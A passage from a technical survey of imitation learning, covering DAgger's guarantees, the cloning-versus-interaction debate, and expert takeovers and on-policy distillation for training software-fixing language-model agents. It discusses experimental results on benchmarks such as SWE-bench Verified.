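| 50 | 25 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 37.2 | 1 |
| 200 | 400 (vacuous) | 114.3 | 2 |

A game in the lecture notes *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017) shows how following a correct rule can prolong an error. In each round the player sees a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons, also labeled 0 and 1. In the first round the right button is the digit shown. In later rounds it is 0 if the digit matches the previous press and 1 if it doesn't. The expert never errs, so the learner can learn the rule perfectly from the demonstrations. But once the learner slips, it presses the wrong button in every round by following the rule, until it slips again. With a 1% chance of a slip in each round, it presses the wrong button about 29 times in 100 rounds.

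### The algorithm

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger to put labels where the learner goes:

1. Run the expert for some episodes and record its states and actions.
2. Train a policy to copy the recorded actions.
3. Run that policy for some episodes, and record the action the expert would choose in each state it visits.
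4. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds, then return the policy that does best in validation.

In step 3, the expert can also take control at random for a share β of the steps, with β shrinking each round. Early policies are poor and may often visit states that later policies never reach, so letting the expert control some steps keeps the data relevant.

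### Recoverability and the guarantee

Let ε now be the policy's rate of disagreement with the expert on its own states. To bound its cost, imagine that the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. With t = 0 the expert does everything, and with t = T the learner does. Raising t by one changes only who acts at a single step. If the two would choose the same action, the cost stays the same. If not, it rises by at most

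$$u=\max_{s,a,t}\big[Q_t^*(s,a)-Q_t^*(s,\pi^*(s))\big]$$

where Q*_t(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s at step t and leaving the remaining steps to the expert. Adding up the T changes gives

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

The constant u measures *recoverability*, which is how much one wrong action can reduce the total reward if the expert takes over immediately. With u = 3, a 1% error rate over 100 steps reduces the total reward by at most 3. If one mistake can ruin the whole episode, u is as large as T and the bound becomes quadratic in T again.

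For the walker, u is largest just before a fall becomes unavoidable, when the right torques would save the episode and the wrong ones would lose up to several hundred steps. Once no expert can save the episode, another wrong action makes almost no difference. Labels on the unrecoverable states that Metz and colleagues' filter removes would therefore have been of little use for this purpose. Labels on slightly earlier states are the most useful.

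Nothing so far ensures that ε is small. DAgger trains each policy to minimize error on all the data collected up to that point. For suitable losses this is a *no-regret* method, meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches ε_N, the error of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one of the policies must do no worse than the average, so Ross and colleagues conclude that after roughly uT rounds, some policy's cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε_N plus a constant.

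That result assumes unlimited episodes in each round. With a few episodes per round, their theorem needs on the order of u²T² rounds, or 10,000 for T = 100 and u = 1, ignoring constants. Their experiments used 20 rounds. The theorem also does not guarantee that ε_N is small, which depends on whether any policy available to the learner can match the expert's labels. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also stresses that DAgger's improved bounds assume an achievable loss on the visited states.

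### Karts, Mario and handwriting

In the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, a human expert supplied the steering labels. The learner was a linear function of the pixels in a 25 × 19 image. The track floated in space, so steering errors ended in falls. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. Cloning did not improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were nearly identical. The policy from SMILe, an older method that blends policies, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

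In the *Super Mario Bros.* experiment, a synthetic expert provided the labels. It was a near-optimal planning program that had access to the game's full internal state and could simulate the exact result of each button press. The learner received 14 yes-or-no features for each cell in a 22 × 22 grid around Mario, for each of the last four images. Features for Mario's condition and recent actions brought the total to 27,152 inputs. Four linear classifiers, one per button, chose an action five times a second. Each of the 20 rounds added 5,000 labels.

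Ross and colleagues measured how far Mario got in randomly generated stages that averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units in length. DAgger reached 2,980 when the learner had full control after the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved each round. Cloning did much worse and stopped improving as the data grew. Its Mario often got stuck against an obstacle without jumping. The expert, a planner, always jumps well before reaching an obstacle, so its own runs contain no states in which Mario is right next to one. DAgger's learner got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those states, and later policies learned to jump.

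The gap between 2,980 and 3,030 is small, but the suggested reason for it concerns coverage. Labels on the learner's states are only as varied as the learner's behaviour. When Mario is stuck, the same state keeps recurring, so thousands of labels may add almost nothing. When the expert occasionally takes control, it frees Mario and the run continues to new states.

The third task was reading handwritten words letter by letter, with the previous prediction as an extra input. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the true previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trains with the learner's own predicted letter instead, raised it to 85.5%. The gain is modest, probably because a wrong letter affects only a small part of the next input.

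### An expert that sees more than the learner

Even the best Mario policy covered only about 70% of an average stage, possibly because the planner used information that the learner didn't have. Suppose a gap lies just outside the learner's grid in some stages but not in others. The planner jumps in the first case and runs on in the second, but the learner receives the same input in both, so no policy can reproduce both labels.

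If o is what the learner observes and a* is the expert's action, then the lowest error any deterministic policy can reach is

$$\varepsilon_{\min}=\mathbb E_{o}\big[1-\max_a P(a^*=a\mid o)\big]$$

with the average taken over the observations that the policy meets. If 10% of them leave the planner's choice split 60 to 40, the floor is 4%. A completed stage takes about 150 decisions, so the learner disagrees with the planner at least six times per stage. More labels on the same states only measure the 60–40 split more precisely. In the guarantee, the floor enters through ε_N, and the extra cost can be as high as uTε_min forever.

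Copying the more common label can also be wrong when the learner lacks information that the planner has. If the planner keeps running 60% of the time, the learner keeps running every time and falls into all the gaps. A cautious player would slow down until the gap came into view. The planner never slows down because it already has the gap's location, so slowing down does not appear among the labels, however many states they cover.

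The published results don't show how much of Mario's 30% shortfall comes from information hidden from the learner, because linear classifiers may also be too simple to copy a planner. Repeating the experiment with the planner restricted to the learner's view would help separate the two causes.

Labels on the learner's states can also be more useful when the expert has information the learner lacks. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compared three kinds of expert for planning under uncertainty. DAgger improved results meaningfully mainly with the expert that knew the future, and only marginally with the two that did not. An expert that knows the future avoids trouble that an ordinary policy runs into, so its demonstrations miss many of the states the learner will meet. Labels on the learner's states cover those missing states, though the error floor remains.

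### The dispute over episode length

For years, the standard argument for DAgger was that its error bound grows with the episode length T rather than with T², as it does for behavior cloning. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* still gives that reason for applying it to language models. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that the gap comes largely from how earlier work analysed cloning.

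The learner's loss relative to the expert can be bounded by counting episodes instead of steps. Let ρ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because both follow the same path until the first disagreement. The learner loses nothing in an episode without a disagreement and at most R, the range of the total reward, in an episode with one. Its expected loss is therefore at most Rρ, and the argument doesn't require converting a disagreement rate on the expert's states into one on the learner's.

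Suppose that 1% of 100-step episodes contain a disagreement and R is 100, so the loss is at most 1. If each of these episodes contains one disagreement, the error per step is 0.01% and T²ε is also 1. If each contains 100, the error per step is 1% and T²ε is 100, although the loss is still at most 1. The quadratic bound holds in both cases, but it is loose in the second because it also covers the most damaging case, where the same number of errors is spread across all the episodes instead of concentrated in 1% of them.

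Cloning can make ρ small by minimising the *logarithmic loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. With a finite set Π of candidate policies and n expert episodes, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{loss in return}\le\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 episodes and R = 100, the loss is at most 1.4 points with 95% probability. This bound depends on the episode length T only if R grows with it. If each step earns up to 1 point, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T, as in DAgger's guarantee.

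The result depends on several assumptions:

- The expert is one of the candidate policies, a condition called *realizability*. Mario's learner almost certainly violates it.
- The expert is deterministic. With a random expert, the number of episodes needed can again grow with T², but this holds for interactive methods too.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. With separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows with T and the quadratic dependence returns.

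Under these assumptions, interaction does not help in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and u = 1 in which every method, whether or not it queries the expert, loses at least a constant times T/n. DAgger keeps a provable advantage when the parameters differ between steps, because its bound then has u in place of R.

Foster and colleagues' experiments included the walker, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps. The learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so realizability held by design. After they rescaled rewards to keep the expert's total the same, the loss did not depend on episode length. In the Atari game *Beamrider*, the loss fell slightly with length. Longer sequences increased the loss in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, which Foster and colleagues attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex expert.

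### Continuous actions

The argument about whole episodes requires the learner to match the expert's action exactly. This is possible when the actions are button presses, but a walker's torques are real numbers, so a learned torque will almost never equal the expert's. Every episode then contains a disagreement, so ρ is 1 and the bound allows any loss up to R.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this is more than a technicality. A smooth function on an interval can be learned from n exact samples with an error of about 1/n, yet the probability of matching it exactly at a new point can stay at zero. They then prove that small errors can grow exponentially when the learner is smooth and either deterministic or random in the same way in every state. Ignoring constants, if the best achievable error on the expert's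 states is ε_n, the error in use can be at least

$$\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\;c\}$$

where the cap c depends on how smooth the policy is. Over 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130. This happens even in systems where disturbances die out quickly by themselves and where the expert also keeps the system stable.

The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations contain too little information to tell which system is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. A learner that does imitate may therefore apply one expert's reactions to the other system, making its small errors grow. If the system is unstable on its own, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid this in the worst case.

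These theorems do not cover DAgger, because they assume that the learner never acts in the environment before deployment. Running the learner would show which reactions make the errors grow, and the expert could label the resulting states. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify remedies that need no interaction, such as *action chunking*, where the policy executes several actions in a row without observing the state in between. In their simulations of a hard case, ordinary cloning with a squared loss drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved it further.

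Another remedy is better coverage, since plain cloning has only limited compounding error if the expert's demonstrations spread widely enough around its usual path. One way to produce this spread is to add noise to the expert's actions, as *MoCapAct* does.

Foster and colleagues' walker results are consistent with this, since a worst-case theorem allows some systems to do better than the worst case. They also found that, on the walker, cloning with squared error did about as well as cloning with logarithmic loss. For an actual robot, episode length alone is therefore a poor guide to whether cloning will fail. Whether small errors shrink or grow under the learned policy matters more, and a few test runs can show that.

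### When labels on learner states are worth having

The most direct practical evidence comes from *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), which held the number of labels fixed and changed only where they were. All policies trained for 10,000 updates, with three random seeds and 511 test scenes:

| Training data | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
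| Expert's own runs | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Matched control with learner states | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Expert's own runs | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| DAgger, one round | 57,125 | 87.1% |
| DAgger, two rounds | 84,429 | 89.0% |
| DAgger, three rounds | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Moving the labels to the learner's own states raised success by 21 points, whereas collecting four times as many labels from the expert's own runs raised it by 12. Most of the benefit came in the first round. The confidence intervals for the gains in the second and third rounds both include zero, so it is unclear whether those rounds helped.

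In theory, such a gain is guaranteed under several conditions. One is **noise in the expert**, which is common when a synthetic expert samples its actions at random. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the expert takes a random wrong turn with probability η at each step, and the learner must match the noise-free expert. At η = 5%, only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations are free of noise. Cloning needs 1/(1 − η) times as many demonstrations for each extra step. With labels on the learner's states, the number of episodes needed grows only with T², where T is the episode length, because the learner can run without noise and each label is useful by itself.

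The advantage depends on the noise level. Over 100 steps, the exponential factor is about 190 at 5% noise, less than T² = 10,000, but nearly 8 billion at 20% noise. These guarantees assume that the learner knows the noise distribution. Sriraman and colleagues extend them to unknown noise if the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is not too strong.

Another condition is **a learner too simple to copy the expert**. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. Cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction from a few episodes.

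*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin et al., 2026) extends this idea to longer tasks. Its method, OVI, only requires the learner to be able to represent the expert's *value function*, which gives the expected return after each action. This can be much simpler than the expert's policy, for example when the expert chooses in an intricate way between equally good actions. The paper proves that no method can take advantage of this simplicity from demonstrations alone without further assumptions. In tests with an expert network 64 units wide, OVI beat cloning and DAgger by the largest margins when the learner's network was much narrower. The guarantee is far from practical because the number of queries grows with the fifth power of the episode length, but the experiments used only ten rounds.

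Without a condition of this kind, a good expert may be of little use. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that if the expert's policy is not among the learner's candidate policies, even asking for the expert's values gives no better guarantee in general. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also concludes that the feedback has to lead the learner towards the best policy it can represent, and that getting closer to the expert may not do that. For example, the Mario learner copies the more common label and runs into every hidden gap.

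The labels may also be needed in states that neither the expert nor the trained policy would visit. In another construction by Foster and colleagues, the label in one state reveals which of two possible experts is giving the feedback. Both experts avoid that state, so demonstrations never include it, and DAgger has no mechanism for steering the learner there. A method that deliberately visits the state once to get a label can identify the expert after a few episodes. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it shows that matching the labels to the learner's own state distribution is not always the best use of an expert.

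## An expert model that takes over a software agent's run

A language model that fixes software bugs works in turns. In each turn it writes some reasoning and a command, for example to search the code, edit a file or run a test, and the computer returns the output. When the model considers the bug fixed, it submits its changes, and a set of unit tests decides whether they work. A run can take up to 80 turns. Lauffer and colleagues train such agents on runs that a learner starts and an expert finishes, which they call *on-policy expert corrections*. They generate each run as follows:

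1. Draw a turn at random between 0 and 30.
2. Let the learner work on the bug until that turn.
3. Rewrite the transcript in the expert's format, including the system prompt and earlier commands, and hand it to the expert. Nothing tells the expert that another model wrote the earlier turns.
4. Let the expert continue until it submits a patch or runs out of turns.
5. Discard the run if it fails any unit test, if the learner submitted before the switch, or if it contains long repetitive stretches.

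Training uses only the expert's turns. If A_i is the agent's output in turn i, H_i is everything in the transcript before it, and the expert takes over at turn k, the loss for one run is

$$-\sum_{i\ge k}\log \pi_\theta(A_i\mid H_i)$$

The learner's turns remain in H_i as context, but the loss does not train the model to reproduce them. The data also don't pair the expert's turns with what the learner would have done next. Despite the name, these takeovers are therefore closer to Metz and colleagues' demonstrations, which also begin in the learner's states.

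In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer gives two practical reasons for switching to the expert only once. DAgger asks the expert for a single action in each state, so it produces no finished expert run that unit tests can check. It also makes the expert process a new history at every turn, while a takeover does so only once. However, every state after the switch depends on the expert's actions, so DAgger's guarantee does not apply.

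### The transcript as part of the state

The state of a bug-fixing task includes the whole transcript as well as the contents of the files, because a language model chooses its next turn from the whole transcript, including its own earlier reasoning and commands. Two runs with identical files can therefore be in very different states.

Lauffer and colleagues print an example in full. The bug was that yamllint, a program that checks configuration files, failed to accept a list of files to skip. The learner spent 29 turns searching the code and reading the same three source files, mostly in chunks of 50 lines, and twice asked for lines beyond the end of a file. It left the code unchanged, but the transcript now ended in more than 20 file views in a row, and a model that continues text will tend to add another.

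The expert's first two turns were also file views, continuing from line 150, where the learner had stopped. It then identified two places that accepted only a single string, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, fixed the code and ran the tests. An expert that starts from the beginning would rarely produce a history like the learner's, so full expert runs contain few examples of how to break out of one.

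### Measuring the drift between transcripts

Lauffer and colleagues measured how far learner and expert transcripts diverge on ten tasks from SWE-smith, a collection of synthetic bug-fixing tasks. They generated 50 runs per model for the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for two learners with 7 and 32 billion parameters that had already trained on Claude's runs. For each turn, an embedding model converted the transcript up to that point into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. They grouped the embeddings in tens, fitted a Gaussian to each group, and averaged the Fréchet distance over all pairs of a learner group and an expert group.

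The distance dips until about turn 10, climbs sharply until turn 30, and then rises more slowly. The curves for the two learners are very similar. Lauffer and colleagues don't explain the dip, but it may occur because most agents begin by opening the same few files.

Each group has only ten embeddings of 4,096 dimensions, so the absolute distances mean little. Comparing groups of expert runs with each other is more informative. This baseline is necessary because even runs of a single model on the same task diverge quickly, often within the first few percent of their tokens (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*). The distance between expert groups stayed low, so neither the small samples nor the ordinary variation between runs can explain the rise. Lauffer and colleagues also plot the KL divergence, which shows a similar trend, but it relies on the same kind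 of Gaussian fit and adds little independent support.

The embeddings cannot show how the learner differs from Claude, because the learner moves away from Claude in this space both when it phrases its reasoning differently and when it edits the wrong file. The mix of runs also changes over time, because only runs that are still unfinished reach turn 40. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs in SWE-agent, the software that Lauffer and colleagues used, are on average 18.5% longer than successful ones on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The later part of the curve therefore probably includes a growing share of runs that are going badly.

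The larger gap for coverage is that the measurement compares only the learner and the expert, not the takeovers or the model trained on them. It therefore gives a reason to collect takeovers but doesn't show whether they cover the right states. One could check this with the same embeddings, for instance by finding the training transcript nearest to each transcript the trained model produces. Coverage is also limited late in the run, because no takeover begins after turn 30, even though the distance is largest there. Every later context in the training data therefore includes at least some of the expert's work.

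### Takeovers compared with full expert runs

In the larger experiment, the learner was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model that had trained on 2,000 of Claude's runs. Lauffer and colleagues collected takeovers by Claude on 2,308 tasks that were new to the learner. They then trained it on different sets of runs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real software issues:

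| Training data | Issues solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learner before this training | 156 | 31.2% |
| 2,000 full expert runs | 172 | 34.4% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 180 | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 full runs | 195 | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 full runs | 200 | 40.0% |

These scores are useful only for comparing training data. *FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model and expert and reached 66.2% on the same benchmark with only 4 billion parameters.

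Replacing some full runs with takeovers added 4.6 points in the smaller comparison and 4.0 in the larger one, with the total number of runs nearly equal. The amount of training text is unlikely to explain this, because a takeover supplies only the expert's part of a run.

Chance is a more serious concern. Bjarnason and colleagues evaluated several agents ten times each on this benchmark, and a single agent's scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If one score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and each gain is roughly twice that. Lauffer and colleagues also retested an existing model with a published score of 40.2% and got 36.4%. A real advantage is likely because the two gains agree, but its size is uncertain. The one-point difference between the two mixtures is too small to distinguish from chance.

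*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) provides independent support from command-line coding tasks, using a different learner and expert. After training on an additional 760 takeovers of at most three turns each, the learner beat the best model trained only on full expert runs by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 10.4). The full-run models compared included one trained on all 15,209 available runs. The learner's training data, including the full runs used to prepare it, cost 83% less to generate than the data for the best full-run model.

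Lauffer and colleagues found in early trials that combining takeovers with full expert runs worked better than using either alone, but they don't isolate the cause. One likely reason is that takeovers contain few expert examples of the opening turns. When they divided about 1,200 takeovers into three nearly equal groups by when the expert took over, the first group contained switches up to turn 6 and the second those from turn 7 to 15, so roughly two thirds of the takeovers have no expert action in the first seven turns. Full expert runs always include expert actions for those turns, which the trained model goes through in every run.

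Full runs may instead help by stopping the model from losing what it has already learned. In the smaller experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter learner, Lauffer and colleagues had to mix in 1,000 of the original Claude runs to keep training stable. Training on takeovers plus only the first ten turns of each full run would help separate the two explanations, because it keeps the opening turns and drops most of the rest.

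In the test results, training on full expert runs reduced loops like the one in the yamllint run as much as training on the two mixtures did, so the advantage of takeovers must come from something else. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the failed runs by cause. Based on their percentages, about 40 runs got stuck in a loop and never submitted a patch before training. That number fell to 28 after training on 3,000 full runs, and to 28 and 29 with the two mixtures. However, GPT-5 saw only the last 20 turns of each run, so it could have missed problems that began earlier.

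### Training on the learner's own turns

When the loss also covered the learner's turns, the score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, barely above the starting point. This 8.2-point drop is too large to attribute to evaluation noise.

A likely explanation is that the unit tests check the run as a whole. In the yamllint run, the tests passed because of what the expert did after the switch, so the success is not evidence that the learner's 29 turns were good. Training on those turns still teaches the model to repeat them. Near-identical turns make this worse because they all push the model in the same direction.

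Training the 32-billion-parameter learner only on its own runs that passed the tests, about 36% of them, still severely lowered its score. Passing runs can contain bad habits, such as many pointless file views, because some tasks are easy enough to solve despite them. The smaller learner's result is evidence against this explanation, since it solved 17% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, whether or not it was trained on its own turns. The smaller learner and its 32-billion-parameter expert were trained on the same kind of data, so they may have written similar turns, but Lauffer and colleagues did not test this.

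**The repetition filter** removes a run if the same action occurs three times in a row, or if a file-reading command occurs at least 20 times in a row. In the larger experiment it removed 45 runs, or 3.6% of the takeovers. Leaving them in lowered the score from 40.0% to 36.4%. In the smaller experiment the filter removed 8.5%, and without it the score fell from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% scored before training. The first drop could be due to chance, but together the two drops suggest that a small number of repetitive runs noticeably lowers the score.

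The loss already leaves out the learner's turns, so the damage presumably comes from the expert's turns. An expert that reads a transcript full of file views may continue the pattern, as Claude briefly did with yamllint. Training on such turns teaches the learner to keep repeating the pattern.

Coverage depends on whether the filter applies to the whole run or only to the expert's part. The learner's part of the yamllint run contains more than 20 file views in a row, so a filter on whole runs would have removed the run. Lauffer and colleagues describe it as part of their training data, which suggests either that the filter doesn't apply to the learner's turns or that the example predates the filtering. If the filter applies to whole runs, it discards the cases in which an expert got a learner out of a long loop, which are among the most useful the method can produce.

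### Early and late takeovers

To study when the expert should step in, Lauffer and colleagues trained three models, each on 372 takeovers from one range of turns and 372 full expert runs:

| Expert takes over at turn | Issues solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 155 | 31.0% |
| 7 to 15 | 162 | 32.4% |
| 16 to 30 | 163 | 32.6% |

They conclude that switching to the expert later improves the model more. The drift measurement makes this plausible, since later takeovers begin where the learner and expert differ most. But the largest difference is eight issues out of 500, or 1.6 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per evaluation, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 14 evaluations of each model.

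Training also adds noise. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used the same base model, the same agent software and runs on SWE-smith tasks. Its models that were trained identically except for the seed differed by 1.1 points on average, even after seven evaluations each. The timing results are therefore compatible with no effect or with a moderate effect in either direction.

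All three scores are also within 1.4 points of the learner's 31.2% before training. Training on 744 runs barely changed the score, which is odd because training on 1,922 runs of the same two kinds raised it to 39.0%. The benefit may require a minimum amount of data or a wide range of takeover times, or one of the scores may be unrepresentative.

The sizes of the three groups are more informative than their scores. Turns 16 to 30 make up 48% of the possible switch points but only about a third of the takeovers in the data, while turns 0 to 6 make up 23% of the switch points and also about a third of the takeovers. A takeover planned for turns 16 to 30 was about half as likely to end up in the training set as one planned for turns 0 to 6. Lauffer and colleagues point out that the learner has more time to submit before a late switch. If the expert also fails more often after inheriting a long,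 confused transcript, the unit tests would remove late takeovers too. Counting the two kinds of loss separately would show how much each contributes.

### Runs that fail the tests

Keeping only successful runs discards a larger share of the runs from states where the expert succeeds less often, so difficult states become rarer in the data. Metz and colleagues' filter on corrections thins out difficult states in the same way.

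The rule for choosing the switch partly counteracts this. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* points out that a fixed range of turns favours long runs, because a short run has often ended before the chosen turn. If half of a learner's runs last 2 turns and half last 100, and switches fall between turns 0 and 30, about 94% of the takeovers come from the long runs. Long runs fail more often, so the fixed range adds difficult situations, some of which the unit tests then filter out. Drawing the switch from the length of each finished run would give both kinds of run equal weight before filtering.

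Past success influenced which tasks Lauffer and colleagues used in their experiment, since the 2,308 tasks came from published expert runs that showed a language model could solve them. Takeovers succeeded 62.3% of the time on these tasks, but only 12% of the time on another 2,476 tasks that turned out to be much harder. If both sets were combined, with one takeover per task, the harder tasks would make up 52% of the attempts but only 17% of the successful runs.

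A low success rate can come from a hard task or from a bad state. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, provide some evidence on bad states. They looked for turns at which a learner's choice of words differed most from an expert's, and let the expert take over eight times from each. The tasks were household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld), all in text form:

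| Environment | Expert from the normal start | Expert from these states | Learner from these states | Learner's failures that a takeover rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 63.1% | 44.2% | 39.9% | 45.2% |
| WebShop | 33.5% | 10.2% | 6.1% | 14.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 32.0% | 27.5% | 18.6% | 51.7% |

The first column comes from separate test tasks, so the comparison with the second is only approximate. Zhao and Yu stress that the expert can still finish from these states and does so more often than the learner. But because the expert also fails often, a success filter would discard 56% of the takeovers in ALFWorld, 72% in ScienceWorld and 90% in WebShop, at the points where learner and expert disagree most.

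Repeated attempts reduce the imbalance. Suppose an expert succeeds 60% of the time from one state and 10% from another. With a single attempt, the first state is six times as likely to enter the data. With eight attempts and one success kept per state, the chances are nearly 100% and about 57%. States from which every attempt fails still add no data, and in WebShop these were about 86% of the states from which the learner itself had failed. The filter also keeps only successful attempts, so a risky edit that passes the tests one time in five appears in the data only when it passes.

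Lv and colleagues show that the missing cases can be valuable, although they studied full expert runs instead of takeovers. Their expert failed all five attempts on 832 of 2,401 tasks. For each of these tasks, they had a model diagnose the failures and write general advice on how to investigate that kind of bug. The expert tried again with the advice and solved more than 26% of the failed tasks. Adding these successful runs to the training data, with the advice removed, raised the trained model's score from 59.6% to 66.2%. Giving the expert five more attempts without advice raised the score only to 63.0%. Hints about the specific bug recovered more tasks than the general advice did, but the resulting model scored only 63.8%, so the number of extra situations in the data does not reliably indicate how much they help.

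Another option is to judge individual turns instead of whole runs. In the data that Slinko and colleagues used, 61% of the expert runs had failed. Training on 5,000 successful runs gave a score of 30.9%, and training on 5,000 failed runs gave 28.5%, compared with 7.0% for the base model, so most turns in a failed run are evidently worth copying. Adding the failed runs to the successful ones lowered the score to 28.5%, but using a second model to mark harmful turns and excluding them from the loss raised it to 32.2%. The gain of 1.3 points over successful runs alone is small but probably real (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). The marking was crude, since the second model found only 28% of the harmful turns in a check against human labels.

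*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tested the success filter on takeovers. Compared with keeping every takeover, filtering lowered accuracy by 0.25 points on HotpotQA, a question-answering task with a search tool, and raised it by 1.2 points on ALFWorld. Both confidence intervals include zero. The expert in the ALFWorld test solved 92.7% of the training tasks from the normal start, so the filter had little to remove. Lauffer and colleagues' harder tasks would test the filter more stringently, because 88% of the takeovers there failed. Keeping all of them would provide about eight times as many runs, but in most of those runs the expert never fixed the bug.

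## Expert labels at every turn or token of the learner's run

When an expert takes over from the learner, the turns in which the learner went wrong remain unlabeled. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* avoids this for software agents by having the expert label every turn of a run, including those the learner carried out.

### Mixing learner and expert turns

The method follows the version of DAgger in which the expert takes control at random for a share β of the steps, but each step is a whole turn and each round collects 512 runs. If the learner opens the wrong file in turn 12, the label for turn 12 is what the expert would have done instead, and the label for turn 13 is what the expert would do next with the wrong file open.

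The paper describes β as falling towards zero, but the settings in its appendix are 1.0 for the first round, 0.8 for the second and 0.6 for the last three. The first round is therefore ordinary cloning, and the expert takes at least 60% of the turns in every later round.

This schedule limits which learner states the data cover. At β = 0.6, a turn that only the learner would take is 2.5 times as common in the learner's own runs as in the mixed runs. After ten such turns in a row, the density ratio is 2.5^10, or about 9,500. Support coverage holds, but long sequences of purely learner-like turns almost never occur. Most of the data consist of isolated learner mistakes soon followed by an expert turn.

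In the variant where the expert finishes the run, the learner acts for the first 0 to 40 turns, and then the expert takes over until the end. Longer learner stretches become more common as training proceeds. This variant covers long uninterrupted learner stretches much better than random mixing does, although every state after the switch depends partly on the expert's actions.

Both variants drop runs that end without a valid patch. They keep runs whose patch fails the unit tests, so they lose fewer difficult tasks than they would if they kept only successful runs.

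### Scoring the learner's own tokens

On-policy distillation provides even denser feedback, because the expert scores every token (a word or part of a word) that the learner writes. The learner produces a response, the expert model computes how probable each of its tokens was, and training raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* uses the reverse KL divergence as the objective to minimise:

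$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_E)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})-\log\pi_E(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})\big]$$

Here π_θ is the learner, π_E is the expert, and x_{1..t} is the text so far. "Reverse" means that the average is over the learner's choices instead of the expert's. Suppose the next token names one of three commands:

| Command | Learner's probability | Expert's probability | Score, log(expert/learner) |
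|---|---|---|---|
| view | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.95 |
| edit | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.41 |
| test | 0.1 | 0.6 | +1.79 |

The scores average −1.10 when weighted by the learner's probabilities, so the reverse KL is 1.10. The learner picks "view" 70% of the time and gets a penalty each time. Thinking Machines scores each token without considering its effect on later tokens.

The feedback covers exactly the states the learner visits, but it may hardly cover the actions the expert prefers. If the learner gave "test" a probability of one in 10,000, it would almost never write that token and be rewarded for it. An expert writing the labels would choose "test" six times in ten, however rarely the learner wrote it. For this reason, Thinking Machines first train the learner to clone expert text, which makes new tokens possible, and then apply on-policy distillation.

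The method originated in generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), by Agarwal and colleagues (2023). In *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart*, Gui, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit GKD with introducing systematic sampling from the learner into language-model distillation. Thinking Machines also name DAgger as an inspiration. In 2025, the Qwen team reported a score of 74.4% on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 hours of reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' replication raised a model from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. The method has since become a standard component of training software. LMSYS (2026), for example, added it to the Miles framework and used it to transfer a shorter reasoning style without any task reward.

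### Results on software issues

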